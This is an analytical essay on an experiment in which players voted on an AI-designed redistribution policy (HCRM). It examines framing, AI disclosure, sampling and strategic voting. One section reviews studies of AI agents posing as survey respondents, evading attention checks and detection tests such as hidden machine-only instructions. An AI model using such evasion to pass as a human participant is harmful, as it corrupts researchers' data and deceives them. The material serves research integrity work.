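The default determines who appears to gain or lose. In the earlier worked round, the players started with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contributed 5, 4, 2 and 0. The table compares what the liberal egalitarian policy pays them with two possible sets of "original" earnings, an equal split and each player's own contribution plus its growth.

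| | Payout | Change from an equal split | Change from own contribution plus growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head player | 4.4 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Tail player 1 | 8.8 | +4.4 | +2.4 |
| Tail player 2 | 4.4 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Tail player 3 | 0 | −4.4 | 0 |

Compared with an equal split, the referee seems to leave the head player alone and move 4.4 coins from the free rider to the player who contributed everything. Compared with the other default, the same referee seems to take 3.6 coins from the richest player and divide them between two poorer ones, while the free rider loses nothing.

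People generally mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called loss aversion. Because the default was an equal split, any referee that divided the fund unequally caused visible losses, and the strict egalitarian referee never did. This should have won votes for equal sharing. But the strict egalitarian referee's two panels differed only in the colour of the bars, so it looked like a referee that did nothing. Some players may have voted for HCRM because they thought a referee ought to do something. The published results don't separate these two effects.

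In the contests against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian policies, both referees changed the original earnings, so much of the effect of presentation should cancel out. Some of it might remain, because HCRM pays less than the liberal egalitarian policy to players who contribute only a little. When one player contributes little, players see a bigger loss for her and bigger gains for the others under HCRM.

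### The libertarian check

Koster and colleagues tested whether starting with equal sharing had influenced the results. In the journal article, they report running extra sessions in which players went through a libertarian block after the practice rounds. In the conditions they checked, "performance was almost identical", and players still preferred HCRM every time. The article gives no figures for these sessions, and the preprint's methods section does not mention them.

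If the summary is accurate, the extra sessions rule out the simplest worry, that players liked HCRM only because they had come straight from equal sharing and anything that rewarded contributors felt like an improvement. The sessions are much weaker evidence about the effect of the default itself, because players still began with equal sharing and the article does not mention any change to the "original project earnings" panel.

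"Still preferred" is also a weak test, because HCRM's vote share against equal sharing could have dropped by ten points and it would still have won. HCRM got 50.9 per cent against the liberal egalitarian policy in unequal groups, so a shift of one point there would have changed the winner. Readers would need to know the vote shares, the rival policies and the number of groups to judge how reassuring the check is.

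### The word "referee" and the charts

Both policies were labelled "referee", so the label could shift votes only if it suited one of them better. It may have suited HCRM better, because a referee is someone with no stake in the game who enforces its rules and penalises fouls, and HCRM's most distinctive feature is that it penalises low contributions. Players may have seen these penalties as part of a referee's job, but they might have seen the same deductions differently if the screen had called them a tax.

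The charts of everyone's results may also have influenced votes. According to the preprint, the vertical axis of the contributions chart always ran from 0 to 10 coins, so a tail player who gave both of her two coins had the same short bar as a head player who gave two out of ten. Under the liberal egalitarian policy, her contribution counts five times as much as his. The chart also showed the coins each player kept, so players could work out the fractions, but coins were easier to compare. If this affected votes, it probably helped the libertarian policy and hurt HCRM. A chart in percentages might have had the opposite effect.

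### Learning by experience or from a description

Most research on this difference uses lotteries. Some people read the prizes and their probabilities, while others sample the lottery repeatedly and work out the odds for themselves. In an experiment by Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), people chose between 3 points for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4. Only 36 per cent of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88 per cent of those who sampled it. A 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, covering more than 70,000 choices, confirmed the gap. Its largest cause was that people sampled too little to see all the outcomes.

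This cause may matter less in the investment game. The preprint notes that most head players gave none, half or all of their coins in the first round, so many groups must have seen early on how harshly HCRM treats someone who gives nothing. The rule behind this treatment was harder to work out, because each group saw only 40 contributions under each policy and players' behaviour was changing as they learned.

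Koster and colleagues defend having players learn about the policies by experience, partly by arguing that it may not always be possible to put AI-designed policies into words. That is a good argument for a network that remembers every round, but HCRM has no memory, and the same article says it can be put into words. Someone could tell players, "You earn more the larger the share of your coins you contribute, and almost nothing if you give much less than half while others give more."

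Their other point, that the result would depend on the description, is harder to answer. A second description might say that HCRM helps players who start with less, and a third that it takes money from people who don't pull their weight. All three are fair summaries, but they would probably appeal to different voters, which is a reason to test several. A vote based on experience also has limits, because people asked to accept a real policy would usually hear an explanation before living under it.

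Descriptions matter in related studies. The veil of ignorance had no significant effect once letters replaced the descriptions of the principles. In the later common-pool study, participants got a fuller explanation of one policy than of the other, so its fairness ratings can't show how much presentation mattered. In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) presented 921 people with hiring scenarios and found that explanations raised their ratings of how fair the outcome and the process were. The decisions were imagined, so this finding may not carry over to votes with money at stake.

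### What if players knew that one referee was an AI?

The researchers did not tell players who or what the referees were, even when HCRM's rival was a person. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred the human referees if they had known which ones were human, but add that people often trust AI with tasks that seem too complex for a person. They leave the question to future studies.

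The closest evidence comes from *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024). Pairs of participants earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. They then chose whether an algorithm or a person with no stake in the result should redistribute the tokens between them. The algorithm drew on the answers of 506 survey participants, so if 76 per cent of them would have left a certain set of earnings unchanged, it did the same with a probability of 76 per cent.

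Participants chose the algorithm over a person in 733 of 1,152 choices, or about 64 per cent. They did so just as often when the person could have favoured a participant who shared their taste in paintings, so fear of bias does not seem to explain the preference. Yet participants were slightly more satisfied with decisions made by people, even after the researchers controlled for the decision itself. Nearly all of the participants were students. They had also read that the algorithm relied on the views of several hundred people, which may have attracted them. HCRM could truthfully be described in a similar way, as a policy trained to win the votes of simulated players who imitate real ones, and players might prefer this description to "designed by an AI".

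Other experiments found that disclosure had a downside. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how socially appropriate it was to split £10 with a stranger in each of 11 ways. Half rated a person's decision, and half rated a decision that a person had delegated to a language model. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what they thought the social norm was, which may differ from their own opinion.

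Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice whether a person or a language model made it. But they rated 8 of the 11 splits as less appropriate when they came from a language model. The equal split was one of these, with a difference of about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. A second experiment, with 1,505 people in the US, used a game in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing. Participants did not judge a language model's rejections differently from a person's. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people hold machines to different norms when they divide resources, but do not object to machines enforcing norms. HCRM does both, so these findings don't predict whether disclosure would reduce its votes. The language model also acted for one of the two sides, which HCRM does not do.

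Telling people that an AI is involved can change how they play as well as how they judge. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran five two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player. In a prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated 49 per cent of the time when they knew ChatGPT was deciding and 56 per cent when they knew a person was. In a trust game, 62 per cent trusted ChatGPT and 74 per cent trusted a person. When participants didn't know which they were facing, their choices didn't lower the players' payoffs compared with choices directed at a person, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. This suggests that merely suspecting an AI was involved had little effect on the 2022 votes. But if players gave less under a referee they knew to be an AI, the fund would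 shrink and HCRM could lose votes even if no one objected to its payouts.

The effect of an AI label may also depend on how harsh the decision is. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), education experts corrected deliberately wrong scores on student work. When a score was too harsh, their corrections were 22 per cent further from the right mark if the score was labelled as an AI's. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The experts seem to have deferred more to a harsh AI than to a harsh person, which would help a policy like HCRM if players reacted the same way. But the experts were reviewing other people's marks, and players might be less forgiving when their own coins are at stake. Research on school decisions is just as divided, according to the overview in *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), with some studies finding that people consider identical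 decisions fairer from a person and others finding the opposite.

Players also have to believe the label. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Gruetzner, 2026), participants could pay to punish people for using a language model on a task. Their punishments were harsher for people who said they hadn't used one than for people who actually hadn't. Players who read that people designed a referee may be just as sceptical.

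### Order, guessing and the name of the game

Koster and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the policies, which averages out a preference for the first or second referee but does not remove it from the data. Suppose one voter in ten always picks the second referee, and HCRM would get 60 per cent of the other votes. HCRM then gets 64 per cent of all votes when it comes second and 54 per cent when it comes first, for an average of 59.

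Counterbalancing works less well if one policy changes how people play under the next. Players who have learned under HCRM that low contributions earn almost nothing may keep contributing generously under its rival, which makes the rival look good. If players don't learn the same lesson under the rival, HCRM gets no such advantage when it comes second. Comparing votes between the two orders in the public dataset could reveal this kind of difference, though it would not establish the cause. The HCMD-zero project offers a cleaner check on order because its first groups voted between two games under the same policy, so a difference between policies could not explain any consistent preference for the second game.

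Participants may also vote for whatever they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. The labels A and B revealed little, but in the contest with equal sharing one referee visibly did nothing, so players could easily guess that the study was about the other one. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured how much such guesses matter by hinting to participants what they expected in 11 standard tasks. Opposite hints moved answers apart by about 0.13 standard deviations on average, which would be about 6.5 percentage points in a nearly even vote. Players in the 2022 study had no explicit hint, so the effect was probably smaller, and it should be smallest when both referees were active.

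In the best-known study of names, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had students play the same prisoner's dilemma as either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". In the first round, about two thirds of the Community Game players cooperated, compared with about one third of the Wall Street Game players. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) also found more cooperation with a community label than with a stock market label, but the difference disappeared when one player moved after seeing the other's choice. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2013) found no effect of social labels in three large experiments where one person simply divided money.

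Names therefore seem to work mainly by changing what people expect others to do. By the time players vote in the investment game, they have watched the others for 30 rounds, so they have less need to guess. If the word "referee" matters, it probably affects early contributions more than the vote itself.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

A direct test would keep HCRM and the liberal egalitarian policy exactly as they are and change only the presentation. Endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 would suit it, because the 2022 vote was close to even there. Researchers would vary four things:

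- **Default:** the practice rounds and the "original" earnings use either equal sharing or each player's own contribution plus its growth.
- **Label:** the screen calls the policies either "referees" or "rules".
- **Description:** players get either no explanation or a short, accurate one of both policies, at equal length.
- **Disclosure:** players either learn nothing about who designed the policies or read which one an AI designed and which one people designed.

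Testing every combination would take 16 versions of the game. In each version, half of the groups would play under HCRM first. After the vote, players would say who they thought had designed each policy, so that the researchers could check whether the players believed the disclosure.

Each of the four comparisons would use all the groups, with half on each side. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points in an almost even vote, with a two-tailed test at the usual 5 per cent level, the number of independent votes needed on each side is

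(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

That is about 785 groups in total. If votes within a group were correlated at ρ = 0.2, the design effect of 1.6 would raise this to 1,256. Rounding up to 80 groups per version gives 1,280 groups, or 5,120 people, nearly three times as many groups as in the original contest between these two policies. The experiment would cost about $61,000 at the $47.32 per usable group that Arechar and colleagues paid. Correcting for testing four effects at once would raise the requirement to about 1,790 groups.

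The presentation effects may also depend on one another. For example, disclosure might reduce votes for HCRM only when players have no explanation of how HCRM works. With 1,280 groups, the researchers could reliably detect a difference between the effect of disclosure with a description and its effect without one only if the difference were about ten points or more. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many groups, about 5,000.

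## Who votes, and would other people vote differently?

The people who voted on HCRM were Prolific and Mechanical Turk users who answered an advertisement aimed at the UK and the US. Koster and colleagues know very little else about them, so it is hard to say whose preferences the vote shares represent.

### What the researchers don't know about the voters

In their 2022 study, Koster and colleagues collected no personal information, so nobody can break the votes down by age, income, education or politics. A policy with 54 per cent of the vote might have won 65 per cent of voters under 40 and 40 per cent of older voters, or it might have been equally popular with both. The researchers could have asked for an age band without identifying anyone.

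The 2025 common-pool experiments have the same gap. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results hold outside the UK and the US, or whether their policy works better for some ages or genders than for others.

It isn't even certain that all the voters were in the two countries, because people sometimes take part from elsewhere. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman investigated suspicious survey responses and found that many that looked automated came from people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. He also found that some people bought and sold Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook. Prolific may have similar problems, since *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* documents irregularities there too. Someone with two accounts could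 also have voted twice in the 2022 study.

The researchers excluded most games that a player abandoned, which removed about 10 per cent of games in the 2025 study. The remaining voters were people with a free half-hour, a reliable connection and enough patience to wait for three strangers. A policy that punishes low contributions can be unpleasant for a few rounds before everyone contributes more. Impatient people might be less willing to put up with that and so might vote differently, but nobody has measured whether they do.

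### The same game in sixteen cities

People in different places can play very similar games quite differently. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 undergraduates play in 16 participant pools, from Boston and Nottingham to Athens, Seoul and Muscat. Their game worked like the practice rounds of the investment game, except that every player had 20 tokens a round.

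In the least cooperative pool, students contributed an average of 4.9 tokens, or about 25 per cent of what they had. In the most cooperative pool they contributed 11.5, or about 58 per cent. In a second version, players could punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed, giving up one token to take three away from somebody else. With punishment, average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 per cent.

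Punishment worked so differently because players in some pools punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had just as harshly as those who had contributed less. Herrmann and colleagues call punishing equal or higher contributors "antisocial punishment". Some of it seems to be revenge, because players who were punished in one round were more likely to punish cooperative players in the next. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against things like tax evasion. Where it was common, punishing free riders did much less to make them contribute.

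Boston and Nottingham, which are in the two countries where HCRM won its votes, were among the three pools with the least antisocial punishment. This matters because HCRM usually pays very little to people who contribute less than about half of their own coins. Koster and colleagues conclude from its success that "humans facing social dilemmas prefer mechanisms that allow for sanction of free riders". But their evidence comes from users of two websites in two countries where students mostly punish free riders and leave cooperators alone.

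It's hard to predict how HCRM would do in Athens or Muscat. People there might resent its penalties and vote against it. But the penalties come from a rule, so there is no other player to take revenge on, and where players often punish the most generous player, people might especially welcome a rule that never does. The details of the game also matter. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) again found that antisocial punishment undermined cooperation in the standard game in Southern Europe, but that punishment raised contributions substantially when the lowest contribution determined what the group earned.

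The 16 pools don't represent their countries. They averaged 70 students each, or about 17 groups, and the researchers deliberately chose students of similar age and class. The differences between cities are more striking because they appear among people with similar backgrounds, but older or poorer people in the same cities might play differently.

Countries also differ in how much inequality their people accept. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) had Americans and Norwegians decide how to divide money between two other people who had done some work. The Americans accepted more inequality than the Norwegians. The two groups disagreed about what was fair but gave similar weight to the total amount of money available. A Norwegian sample might therefore have favoured the strict egalitarian policy more than the British and American players did.

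Different players could also have led the AI to a different policy. HCRM learned from virtual players that imitated British and American participants, including how soon a head player stops contributing when a policy pays her too little. If head players elsewhere stop sooner, a policy trained on them would probably have to pay them more. So HCRM could lose the vote in another country even if the same method, used to train a new policy on local players, would work well there.

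A basic comparison of two countries would not be very expensive. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference in HCRM's vote share, researchers would need about 392 independent votes in each country, or 98 groups of four. If votes within a group were correlated at ρ = 0.2, they would need 157 groups in each country.

### Adjusting a sample to match a population

Pollsters often reweight an unrepresentative sample. They count underrepresented people's votes more and overrepresented people's votes less until the sample matches the population.

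Suppose, with invented numbers, that younger people make up 60 per cent of the players and give a policy 60 per cent of their votes, while older people make up the other 40 per cent and give it 45 per cent. Its total is

0.60 × 60 + 0.40 × 45 = 54 per cent.

If younger people are only 35 per cent of the population, the reweighted total is

0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 45 = 50.25 per cent.

The policy's comfortable win has become nearly a tie, although nobody has changed their vote. If younger people made up less than a third of the population, the policy would lose.

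Each older person's vote now counts as 1.625 votes and each younger person's as about 0.58. The weighting makes the result less precise because it depends heavily on fewer people. With 1,000 independent votes, the reweighted result would be about as precise as one from 793 equally weighted votes.

Koster and colleagues can't make this correction for age because they did not record it. But recording it would only have helped if the older people in the sample voted like older people in general. Suppose that all the older players were patient, because the impatient ones had quit or never signed up. Patient older people give the policy 45 per cent of their votes, but impatient ones would give it 35 per cent, and they make up half of all older people. Older people's true support is then 40 per cent, and the policy's support in the whole population is

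0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 40 = 47 per cent.

The policy loses, but it still gets 50.25 per cent in the reweighted sample. No weighting by age can correct this error, because the sample contains no impatient older people whose votes could count for more. Researchers would need either to recruit such people or to assume how they would vote.

Reweighting has another problem in a group game, because how people vote depends on whom they played with. In the example, if the software formed groups at random, only 2.6 per cent of groups in the experiment (about 11 of 442) would consist entirely of older people, compared with 17.9 per cent (about 79 of 442) if groups were drawn from the population. If older people contribute less, for example, these groups would have a smaller fund and might prefer a different policy. Giving an older player's vote more weight doesn't show how she would have voted after 30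 rounds with three other older people.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by inviting randomly selected members of the public. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, write that general population surveys often produce poorer estimates when they use panels that people choose to join. Many official and academic surveys have switched to panels whose members are selected at random. Researchers who used such a panel for the investment game would still have to get four members online at the same time and keep them there.

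### AI agents among the players

A newer worry is that some participants may be bots. Language models are very unlikely to have affected the votes on HCRM, because the preprint came out ten months before ChatGPT. Simple scripts that click at random had long existed, but random votes would mostly have pulled HCRM's share towards 50 per cent. The problem is more serious for anyone who repeats the experiment now.

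Westwood built an AI agent that fills in surveys by itself, and it passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out that researchers designed such checks to catch careless people, and that language models are good at following instructions.

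AI agents can pass as human respondents, but this does not show how many take part in surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that many agents failed but almost no people did. The most effective one checked for typing that was too fast or too even, or for suspicious pasting. Others hid an instruction that only a machine would read, or tried to get an agent to reveal abilities that people don't have.

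The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of these five tests.

| Where respondents came from | Respondents | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

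Of the online platforms, the two from the 2022 study have the lowest and highest failure rates. Prolific's rate is not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate, while Mechanical Turk's is far higher. A failed test does not prove that an AI agent took it, because people who look up answers or paste in text can fail too.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports much lower rates in another study, a 2026 preprint. Fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies seemed to come from AI, compared with 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific has not released the tool. The study used participants with high approval ratings, which probably lowered the rates. The study's lead author thinks the flagged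 responses came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were poor and real chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. Mechanical Turk did worst in both studies.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that runs its own account on a platform. The last is much harder to set up, because Prolific and CloudResearch keep a history of each account, check devices and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. One of the five researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in this argument. But Zhang and colleagues also concluded that enrolment procedures on platforms with low failure rates seem to prevent anyone from launching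 many agents at once.

Open survey links don't protect against fake responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers shared through social media and professional groups in 2025. It collected 32 responses in three weeks, then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and the researchers suspected that AI had produced most of them.

Survey participants seem to get help from a chatbot more often than they have one complete the whole survey. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45 per cent of participants in a small study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Many of the answers read as if a chatbot had written them, although copying does not prove that someone used one. The paper also cites a study in which up to 24 per cent of people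 used a language model after being asked not to.

### Is a live game safer than a survey?

All of these figures come from surveys or written tasks. People should be less tempted to ask a chatbot for help in a live game, because they only have to choose a number of coins. An agent would also have to get through a lobby and keep pace with three other players for 34 rounds. That makes it awkward to run dozens of agents at once, but two minutes per screen should be enough time for a single agent.

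In other ways, the game is easier to cheat. Players don't type any text, so the most effective test by Zhang and colleagues wouldn't work. Researchers could add a written question, but a person could answer it themselves and let an agent play the game. Timing alone is a poor substitute. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested that bots had entered one of their experiments on Prolific, based on unusual patterns in response times. A critic replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that such patterns don't imply bots. The team accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but still considers experiments like theirs vulnerable.

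The game also pays better. In a worst-case test by Zhang and colleagues, an expert who knew what the tests were built an agent that passed all four of the tests it tried to evade. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would lose money. The 2022 game paid up to £8, which makes the cost less clearly prohibitive, although an agent might need more computing for 34 rounds than for one survey. The cost will probably fall.

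An agent does more damage in a game because it affects the other players, who would then be voting partly on how a machine had played. If 6 per cent of players were agents, about 22 per cent of groups would contain at least one. If 41 per cent were, 88 per cent of groups would.

The agents' own votes can also affect the result. If 6 per cent of voters chose at random, a policy that 60 per cent of people prefer would get 59.4 per cent. But agents that run on the same model may all vote the same way. If people were evenly split and the 6 per cent all chose HCRM, it would get 53 per cent and lead by nearly as much as it really did over the liberal egalitarian policy.

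Chatbot advice could also make human players more alike. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make choices in 30 tasks, including contributing to a common fund and redistributing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. On average, the conversation brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. If players in the investment game took similar advice, groups would differ less, and their votes would be weaker evidence of what people want when they decide for themselves.

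Stricter checks have a cost too. Rilla and colleagues warn that they could make participants more suspicious that the others are bots.

Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, so a team that is not already a customer can no longer recruit from both of the original platforms. Given the failure rates, such a team should probably use Prolific alone, even though that makes its sample less like the 2022 sample.

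### What an unrepresentative sample can still show

An unusual sample doesn't make the 2022 comparison unfair. Every group played under both policies, and the software assigned endowments at random, so the same kind of people played under HCRM and the alternative policy, and in equal and unequal groups. The sample can't explain why these players preferred HCRM to equal sharing, or why HCRM did so much better against the liberal egalitarian policy in equal groups than in the most unequal ones.

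The players also behaved much as earlier research would predict. Koster and colleagues found that contributions fell under equal sharing and that head players' contributions rose under the libertarian policy, both of which had happened in previous experiments. Arechar and colleagues ran their game both online and in a laboratory and found the same basic patterns of cooperation and punishment. These results make it unlikely that most online players were confused or clicking at random.

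Agreement with laboratory results is weak evidence about everyone else, because laboratory participants are usually students, often in rich Western countries. HCRM's large wins over equal sharing and the libertarian policy are more likely to carry over to other people than its tiny lead over the liberal egalitarian policy in unequal groups. A slightly different mix of players could have reversed that lead.

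## Can players gain by voting against their own preference?

Koster and colleagues write that there was "no opportunity to vote strategically" in their game. This is true of the ballot itself, because a player choosing between two policies cannot get a better result by voting for the one she likes less. But the argument covers only her vote, and it assumes that the vote affects nothing except which of the two policies her group plays under next.

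### Why honesty is best with two policies

Suppose a player prefers policy A to policy B. In the 2022 lottery, voting for A always adds 25 percentage points to A's chance of being chosen, whether she prefers A because it pays her more or because she thinks it is fair.

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a better result by misreporting her preference. Simple majority rule between two policies, A and B, is strategy-proof. The table shows how many percentage points a player adds to A's chance of winning by voting for A instead of B, assuming a coin toss settles ties.

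| Other players voting for A | Lottery (2022 study) | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +25 | 0 |
| 1 | +25 | +50 |
| 2 | +25 | +50 |
| 3 | +25 | 0 |

Under majority rule, an honest vote never hurts the voter, but it changes nothing when the other three players agree. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, an honest vote adds 37.5 points on average, which is more than under the lottery. If each has a 90 per cent chance of voting for A, it adds only 13.5 points.

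So the lottery isn't what prevents strategic voting in the 2022 game. Having only two options does that.

### What changes with a third policy

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that if a voting rule uses no chance and can produce at least three different winners, then either one voter always gets her favourite or somebody can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, and the result is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

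Suppose nine people choose between the libertarian policy (L), HCRM (H) and an egalitarian policy (E), with these invented preferences:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | L | H | E |
| 3 | H | E | L |
| 2 | E | H | L |

Under plurality rule, each person votes for one policy and the policy with the most votes wins. If everyone votes honestly, L wins with four votes to three for H and two for E, although five of the nine people like L least. If the two supporters of E vote for H instead, H wins 5–4 and they get their second choice instead of their last. Either of them could also gain by switching alone, because that would produce a 4–4 tie between L and H.

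The three supporters of H could also stop L by voting for E. Each camp would prefer that the other switch. If both switch, H gets two votes, E gets three, and L still wins.

Strategic votes also mislead anyone who reads the ballots as preferences. After E's two supporters switch, E has no votes, so an AI trained on those ballots would learn that nobody wanted an egalitarian policy.

A series of two-policy votes does not solve the problem. Suppose the nine people first choose between H and L, and the winner then faces E. With honest votes, H beats L 5–4 and then beats E 7–2. But the two supporters of E can get their first choice by voting for L, their least favourite, in the first contest. L then beats H 6–3, and E beats L 5–4 in the final. Players in the 2022 study voted only once, so they had no later contest to influence.

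### What an honest lottery costs

Adding chance to a voting rule offers a narrow way around the theorem. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules in which the votes determine each option's probability of winning. He found that the strategy-proof ones are all lotteries over two kinds of rule. A "unilateral" rule lets only one person affect the result, and a "duple" rule restricts the result to a fixed pair of options.

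A majority vote between two fixed policies is a duple rule, meaning that only two outcomes are possible. The lottery in the 2022 game gives each policy a chance equal to its vote share, which is the same as drawing one of the four ballots at random and following it. The lottery is therefore a mixture of unilateral rules, each of which lets one player's ballot decide the outcome. Economists call this random dictatorship.

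Some strategy-proof lotteries can choose a policy that everyone likes less than another. For example, if a group draws two policies at random and holds a majority vote between them, everyone might prefer a third policy to both. Random dictatorship avoids this. A rule is efficient if it never picks a result when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), random dictatorship is the only rule that is both strategy-proof and efficient when no voter is indifferent between options.

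With the nine voters above, random dictatorship gives L a 4/9 chance of winning, H 3/9 and E 2/9. If a supporter of E switches to H, she moves a 1/9 chance of winning from her favourite to her second choice, so she has no reason to switch. But L still wins 44 per cent of the time, though five people rank it last. A policy that everyone ranked second would never win, however much they liked it.

Reducing the role of chance brings back the original problem. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a rule that leaves less to chance and satisfies a condition about unanimous voters is either open to manipulation or dictatorial. In the investment game, the lottery does little harm because it settles only four rounds for one group. But if a country used the lottery, a policy with 54 per cent support would lose 46 per cent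 of the time.

Indifferent voters cause another problem. Suppose three of four players prefer A, and the fourth, who would be paid the same under either policy, picks B at random. B then has a 25 per cent chance of being used, even though nobody prefers it. Letting her abstain would fix this when there are only two policies, but *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* shows that with more policies, no extension of random dictatorship to indifferent voters is both efficient and strategy-proof.

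### Playing to influence the other voters

Players knew about the vote before they tried either policy. A player who wanted one policy to win could therefore change her contributions to make the other look bad to her group, even if she then voted honestly.

How well it would work depends on the policy. Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, and all four players have been contributing everything. Under both the strict and the liberal egalitarian policies, each player gets 8.8 coins a round. The table shows what happens if one player stops contributing.

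| Policy | Who stops | Change in her own total | Change for each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | A tail player | +2.4 | −1.6 |
| Liberal egalitarian | The head player | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | A tail player | −4.8 | +0.8 |

A tail player who tried to sabotage the liberal egalitarian policy would lose money and make that policy more attractive to everyone else. Sabotage can't work under the libertarian policy, because nobody's payout depends on what the others contribute.

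The head player is in a much stronger position to influence the vote. If she withheld her coins under the liberal egalitarian policy, each tail player would lose 24 coins over ten rounds, six times a tail player's endowment, and she would earn more herself. That could easily change three votes. Researchers could not tell from the data alone whether she was trying to influence the vote or just looking after her own earnings, since she would withhold her coins in either case.

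Researchers could test whether expecting a vote changes how head players contribute by telling half the groups about the vote only after they had played under both policies. If head players contributed differently in those groups than in the others, knowing about the vote would probably be the reason.

Players could not build up a good reputation with HCRM, which has no memory of earlier rounds, but they could with the human referees.

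### Voting on principle

A player may also vote for the policy she considers right even though the other would pay her more. Political scientists call this expressive voting if she does it for the satisfaction of supporting that policy rather than to affect the result. Such a vote misrepresents her preference only if "preference" means her financial interest.

The expected loss from such a vote is the chance that it decides the result, multiplied by what the voter would lose if it did. In the earlier example of a tail player choosing between the libertarian and liberal egalitarian policies, she would lose an average of 2.4 of the 9.6 coins at stake by voting on principle.

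Now suppose she is one of 1,001 people deciding the same question by majority rule, and each of the others has a 54 per cent chance of voting for one of the policies. Her vote matters only if the other 1,000 split evenly, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand. Voting on principle would now cost her about a hundredth of a coin on average. If people are more willing to vote on principle when it costs them less, a large referendum on HCRM could turn out differently from votes in groups of four, even with the same voters and the same money at stake for each of them.

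Experiments have given mixed results on whether people vote differently when their vote is unlikely to decide the result. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, found evidence that people vote more ethically in that situation. Tyran (2004), in *Voting When Money and Morals Conflict*, had participants vote on whether to tax everyone and donate the money. He found little support for the idea that people vote morally because one vote is unlikely to change what they pay. Participants tended to approve the donation when they expected others to approve it too.

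### Voting to shape what the AI learns

In the HCMD-zero project, the researchers also used votes to train the next version of the policy. Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained this way is "only as good as the democratic process allows", and give strategic voting as an example of what can go wrong.

A voter who knew about the training could have a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose a head player enjoyed the second of her two games more, but the first had paid head players better. She might vote for the first game to teach the AI that paying head players more wins votes.

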